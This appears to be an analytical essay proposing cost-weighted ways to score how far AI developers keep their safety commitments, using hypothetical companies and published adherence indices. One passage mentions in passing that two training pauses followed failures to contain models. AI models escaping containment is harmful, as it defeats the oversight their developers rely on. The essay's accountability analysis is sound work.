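Developers may not choose their commitments by value for money. Redwood Research expects them to do so if the people pressing for safety understand the risks and can decide what to ask for, as when valuable employees negotiate over a company's policies. If the pressure comes from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff, a developer has reason to choose whatever satisfies them at the lowest cost. Such measures tend to be easy to explain and to check from outside, as a published report is. A rehearsed emergency stop also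 costs a developer very little, but it is harder for outsiders to see.

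## Weighting a breach record by cost

An adherence score measures how far a developer has kept its commitments. Published scores either count every commitment equally or weight commitments by importance, so a developer can score well by keeping many cheap ones. Weighting each commitment by what it costs to keep makes the score a better guide to what a developer does when a commitment becomes expensive.

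### Existing adherence scores

Four published scores cover safety commitments, and each measures something different. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* checks whether companies kept the promises they made to the White House from 2023 onwards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades safety practices in general. The Midas Project (2025) tracked whether companies had done what they agreed to at the Seoul summit. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies companies published after that summit.

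| Score | What it covers | How it weights items | Latest results |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* | 30 yes-or-no indicators for 16 companies, using what they had published by the end of 2024 | Equally | Mean 53%, OpenAI 83%, Apple 13% |
| Future of Life Institute | 37 indicators for nine companies, in six domains | Reviewers decide within each domain, and the domains count equally | Anthropic C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind C, three companies F |
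| The Midas Project | Whether 16 companies had met the Seoul commitments by February 2025 | One letter grade for each company | Anthropic highest with B−, six companies F |
| Stelling and colleagues | 65 criteria for the text of 12 safety frameworks | By importance for managing risk | Median 18%, Anthropic 34%, Cohere 8% |

Counting indicators equally gives more weight to commitments that have more indicators. The White House study divides each of eight commitments into two to seven indicators. Public reporting has seven, so it makes up 23% of a company's score, while rewards for outsiders who find flaws have two and make up 7%. Dividing the commitments differently would change the scores even if the companies' behavior stayed the same.

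None of the 30 indicators concerns delaying, withholding or pausing a model, because the White House commitments included no such promise. All 16 companies met the indicator for reporting their models' capabilities, which they have commercial reasons to publish anyway. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30. Its broken pledge of computing power for the Superalignment team did not affect its score, because it had not made that pledge at the White House.

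Whether companies keep their promises is a small part of the AI Safety Index. The Seoul commitments are one of ten indicators in one of the six domains, so they would determine less than 2% of the overall grade if a reviewer weighted those ten equally. The evidence that Anthropic had substantially implemented its framework was the company's own survey response. The Future of Life Institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, but each reviewer decided how much that mattered.

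Stelling and colleagues use fixed weights, but they score what a framework promises rather than what the company does. They mention that xAI released Grok 4 without the evaluation results its framework had promised, but this did not lower xAI's score. The Midas Project looked at conduct and found that ten of the 16 companies had not fulfilled every part of the Seoul commitments by the deadline. But the main thing due by then was a published policy, one of the cheapest promises to keep.

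### The weighted score

A cost-weighted score includes only commitments that have come into force:

*weighted score = sum of the weights of commitments kept / sum of the weights of all commitments triggered*

A continuous commitment, such as monitoring, counts as triggered for as long as it applies.

Suppose two companies have each had 20 cheap promises come due, which cost $1m each to keep, and two costly ones, which cost $50m each.

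| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap promises kept | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Costly promises kept | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Unweighted score | 82% | 55% |
| Score with weights of 1 and 50 | 15% | 92% |
| Score with weights of log(1 + cost in $m) | 57% | 68% |

When each promise is weighted by its cost, a company's score is the share of the total cost that it paid. Keeping all 22 promises would have cost each company $120m. Company A paid $18m of that and Company B paid $110m.

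The drawback is that one very expensive promise can determine almost the whole score. If keeping one promise meant withholding a model at a cost of $3.7bn, 20 other promises at $1m each would make up about half of one percent of the total. Using the logarithm of cost reduces this effect. In the example where one promise costs 50 times as much as another, it counts 5.7 times as much instead of 50.

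But logarithmic weights depend on the unit of measurement. If the analyst enters the same costs in thousands of dollars instead of millions, A leads by 78% to 57%. They also depend on how the analyst divides up the promises. A $50m promise split into fifty $1m parts would weigh almost nine times as much. Weights equal to cost have neither problem, so it is better to use those and publish the score with and without the largest promise.

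The weight should be the cost the developer expected at the trigger, minus any cost it would have borne anyway. If there was a 50% chance that B would have made the same two sacrifices for commercial reasons, each costly promise gets a weight of 25 instead of 50, and B's score falls from 92% to 86%.

B's high score doesn't mean B is the safer company. Some of the ten cheap promises it broke may have mattered more for safety than the two costly ones it kept.

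### Weights chosen to suit a conclusion

An analyst who wants A to lose can look for weights that make it lose. Cost estimates offer a wide range of weights to choose from, since the low and high figures for one commitment can differ by a factor of 20.

Changing the weights often affects two companies' scores much more than their ranking. Company A kept eight more cheap promises than B, and B kept two more costly ones than A, so B ranks higher whenever a costly promise counts more than four times as much as a cheap one. Suppose the cheap promises are reports that cost the example lab $2m each, and the costly ones are month-long delays that cost between $46m and $920m each. A costly promise then counts between 23 and 460 times as much as a cheap one. B ranks higher across that whole range, while its score rises from 85% to 99% and A's falls from 27% to 2%.

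The analyst should publish the cost estimates before checking which companies kept which promises, and use the same method for every company. The results should include the unweighted scores and the ratio between the promises' costs at which two companies would swap places in the ranking. If the plausible ratios fall on both sides of that point, the analyst should not rank the two companies. The analyst should also check any estimates that come from the companies, because each would benefit from exaggerating the cost of the promises it kept.

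### Promises never triggered

Most of the safety policies that METR surveyed contain conditions for halting a release or development, but many of those conditions may never have been met. A company that has not yet had to pause has not shown whether it would.

The White House study counts some promises as kept when they don't apply. Eight of the 16 companies made no models that produce sound or images, yet most of those eight received full marks for watermarking such output. The average score for that commitment was 92.2% across all the companies and 83.9% among those it applied to. Weighting by cost would make this mistake much more serious. If A had eight more promises, each weighted at $50m and none triggered, counting them as kept would raise its score from 15% to 80%.

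The analyst should leave promises that have not been triggered out of both sums and list them separately. However, the developer usually runs the test that determines whether a promise applies. Gallagher notes that after the dispute over Grok Code Fast 1, xAI released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49% on the same honesty benchmark, just within the 50% limit. One close result is weak evidence of manipulation. Still, when a close result determines whether a costly promise applies, the analyst should calculate the weighted score with and without that promise until somebody outside the company has checked the test.

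A skipped test should count for more than the price of the test. If the example lab skips a $1m outside test, it saves the $1m and avoids an expected loss of up to $46m (a 5% chance of a month's delay), so the broken promise should have a weight of up to 47. With a weight of 1, a company could protect its score by not looking for faults.

### Partial compliance

A yes-or-no score can't distinguish a company that did most of what it promised from one that did nothing. The White House study acknowledges that this may be reductive. It also gives credit for a constructive step even when the company did something else that worked against it. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Stelling and colleagues use seven levels from 0% to 100%, which retains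 more information but requires more judgement.

Cost weights let the analyst credit a company for the share of the cost it bore. A developer that promises to wait 30 days and waits 12 gets about 40% credit. If OpenAI's Superalignment team received 1–2% of the company's computing power, OpenAI gets 5–10% credit if it promised 20% a year, or 20–40% if it promised 5% a year.

This rule is harsh on late reports. If the example lab releases a model three weeks before its report is ready, it still spends $2m on the report but avoids the $660m it would have lost by waiting. It has borne 0.3% of the cost of keeping its promise, even though the public eventually gets the whole report.

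Some promises are useful only if the company keeps them in full, so partial compliance with them should count as a breach. For example, a lab that promises to stop a dangerous training run but continues it on a quarter of the chips may bear most of the cost of stopping without removing the danger.

Companies and their critics may also disagree about what a promise requires. OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex depended on its reading of an arguably ambiguous rule, and Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such disputes before a model's release. Until one can, the analyst should publish the score under both readings. If one of B's two costly promises were in dispute, B would score 50% under one reading and 92% under the other.

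### Secret breaches

Outsiders often find it harder to tell whether a company has kept a costly promise than a cheap one. Weighting by cost therefore makes the score depend most on the promises outsiders know least about, which is a more serious problem than any uncertainty about the weights.

The White House study treats a lack of public evidence as failure. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Some may have had good security but preferred not to describe it. Treating a lack of evidence as success would be no better, because it would reward companies for hiding breaches.

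An analyst can instead give partial credit that depends on how likely a breach would have been to come out. Let *p* be the probability that the company kept the promise, judged before looking for evidence of a breach, and *d* the probability that a breach would have become public by now. If no breach has come to light:

*credit = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))*

Suppose *p* is 50%. For a promise to publish a report, *d* might be 90%, which gives a credit of 91%. For a promise about the use of computing power, *d* might be 20%, which gives a credit of only 56%. If both of B's costly promises were of the second kind, its score would fall from 92% to 55%, still well ahead of A, whose breaches are known.

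This rule still favours a company that hides its breaches over one that admits them. Outside audits would reduce that advantage. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines them as rigorous checks by third parties with deep, secure access to non-public information. If auditors could confirm that a company had kept a promise, the analyst could give full credit for it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also mentions Goodhart's law, people's tendency to pursue a measure instead of what it is meant to measure. A company could try to raise its cost-weighted score by promising to forgo a valuable activity that it never intended to do. Leaving the baseline out of the weights prevents this, if the analyst can estimate the baseline.

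### Promises rewritten before they become expensive

A developer can avoid a breach by changing the promise first, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of safety frameworks, using a language model for the first round of coding. Zhu found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment.

Zhu also checked whether developers' own accounts of their revisions identified each material change. The accounts did not identify 64% of the changes, or 30% on a more lenient standard that counts any mention of the commitment or its kind. On the stricter standard, they missed 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. An analyst therefore has to compare the old and new texts rather than rely on the developer's account. The analyst also has to save dated copies, because developers replaced nine files with altered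 text under the same web address or version label.

An analyst can score such changes by adapting Zhu's categories. A dropped promise counts as a broken one, weighted by what the developer would have expected to pay to keep it over the following year.

| What happened to the promise | How to score it |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | As before |
| Strengthened or added | Use the new wording from the day it takes effect |
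| Weakened | Charge the fall in expected cost over the next year |
| Removed | Charge the whole expected cost over the next year |
| Moved to another document | No charge if it is still binding, otherwise treat it as weakened or removed |

Suppose B has also promised to withhold any model that fails a certain test. Each year there is a 10% chance that a model fails, and withholding it would cost $400m. If B removes the promise, it is charged 10% of that, or $40m, and B's score falls from 92% to 69%. If a model then fails within a year and B releases it, a charge of $400m replaces the $40m, and the score falls to 21%. The old promise should stay in the record for at least a year after its removal, because otherwise a company could withdraw it the day before a release and take only the smaller charge.

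Developers sometimes have good reasons to change a promise, such as finding that a test doesn't measure the danger. The analyst should therefore not count the change against the developer if it gives notice and replaces the promise with one that is at least as demanding. Cost alone is not enough to judge whether the replacement is as demanding, because an expensive replacement can be useless.

Penalizing withdrawals could discourage developers from making ambitious promises. A company that promised only five reports at $1m each, and published them all, would score 100%. The analyst should therefore publish the total weight of the triggered promises next to the score, because 92% on promises that cost $120m to keep is better evidence of willingness to bear costs than 100% on promises that cost $5m.

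### The chance of keeping a promise at a given cost

Instead of combining everything into one score, an analyst can estimate how the chance of keeping a promise changes with its cost. The result is a cost-response curve. A simple version uses the odds, meaning the chance that the company keeps the promise divided by the chance that it breaks it:

*odds of keeping = k / cost^b*

If cost is measured in millions of dollars, *k* is the odds for a promise that costs $1m, and *b* measures how quickly the odds fall as the cost rises. The curve needs no weights, and people can use it to predict what the company will do the next time a promise becomes expensive, which is usually what they want to know from a breach record. B's broken cheap promises would also lower its odds at the cheap end of the curve instead of almost disappearing from the total.

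Most companies have few costly cases to learn from. Suppose an analyst knows nothing about B's chance of keeping a costly promise and considers every value from 0% to 100% equally likely (a uniform prior). If the chance is *p*, B will keep two promises out of two with probability *p*². After seeing B do so, the analyst should put the probability that *p* is below any given value *x* at *x*³. Setting *x*³ to 5% gives *x* of about 37%, so the analyst can be 95% sure only that B's chance of keeping a costly promise is above about 37%.

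The same method gives a range for each of the four parts of the example. Each true chance has a 5% probability of being below its range and a 5% probability of being above it.

| | Kept | Range for the true chance |
|---|---|---|
| Company A, cheap promises | 18 of 20 | 73–96% |
| Company B, cheap promises | 10 of 20 | 33–67% |
| Company A, costly promises | 0 of 2 | 2–63% |
| Company B, costly promises | 2 of 2 | 37–98% |

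Adding costly cases raises the lower limit slowly. If a developer has kept every promise, the limit passes 50% after four promises, 80% after 13 and 90% after 28. No developer is likely to keep 28 very expensive promises while its leadership and finances stay roughly the same.

The evidence that B is more reliable than A looks stronger. With uniform priors, there is a 95% probability that B is more likely than A to keep a costly promise. But that figure depends on the priors. If the two companies were equally reliable and kept two of the four costly promises between them, there would still be a one-in-six chance that both were B's.

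A real record is even harder to interpret. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, but it is uncertain whether its commitment caused the pauses. If it did, they count as two costly promises kept. If OpenAI's promise of computing power for Superalignment also counts as broken, it has kept two of three, and the lower limit is 25%. But the pauses began two months apart, and both followed failures to contain its models, so they may reflect a single decision to be more careful. In that case, OpenAI has kept one of two, and the lower limit is 14%.

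### Why cheap cases don't solve the problem

It is tempting to fit the curve to the many cheap cases and extend it to the costly ones. But very different curves can fit the cheap cases equally well. Suppose a company has kept 18 of 20 promises that cost $1m each, and nothing more expensive has come due. Both of these curves fit perfectly:

| Cost of the promise | Chance of keeping it if cost makes no difference (*b* = 0) | Chance of keeping it if the odds fall tenfold when cost rises tenfold (*b* = 1) |
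|---|---|---|
| $1m | 90% | 90% |
| $10m | 90% | 47% |
| $100m | 90% | 8% |

Differences in cost among the cheap promises help only a little in testing whether cost affects how often the company keeps its promises. Suppose half of them cost $0.5m each and the other half $2m each. If cost makes no difference, the company would be expected to keep 90% of each group. On the steeper curve, it would be expected to keep 95% of the first group and 82% of the second. An analyst would need about 50 promises in each group for that 13-point gap to reach twice its standard error, the usual threshold for taking a difference seriously.

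Even several hundred cheap cases would not show whether the curve keeps the same shape at $100m. A company might keep every promise up to some limit and break all the more expensive ones. Different people may also be responsible for cheap and expensive promises. A member of staff can forget a report, while the chief executive and the board decide whether to withhold a model. This difference could explain B's record, which doesn't fit a falling curve well. If B keeps half of its cheap promises and is no more reliable when the cost is higher, it had at most a 25% chance of keeping both expensive ones.

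Combining the records of several developers would provide more cases in which keeping a promise was costly. Ten companies with two such cases each would give 20, enough for a rough estimate of how often the industry keeps costly promises. An analyst would learn much less about any one company without assuming that they all behave alike. The estimate would probably also be too high, because developers can withdraw a costly promise they expect to break, and a promise withdrawn before it is triggered isn't counted.
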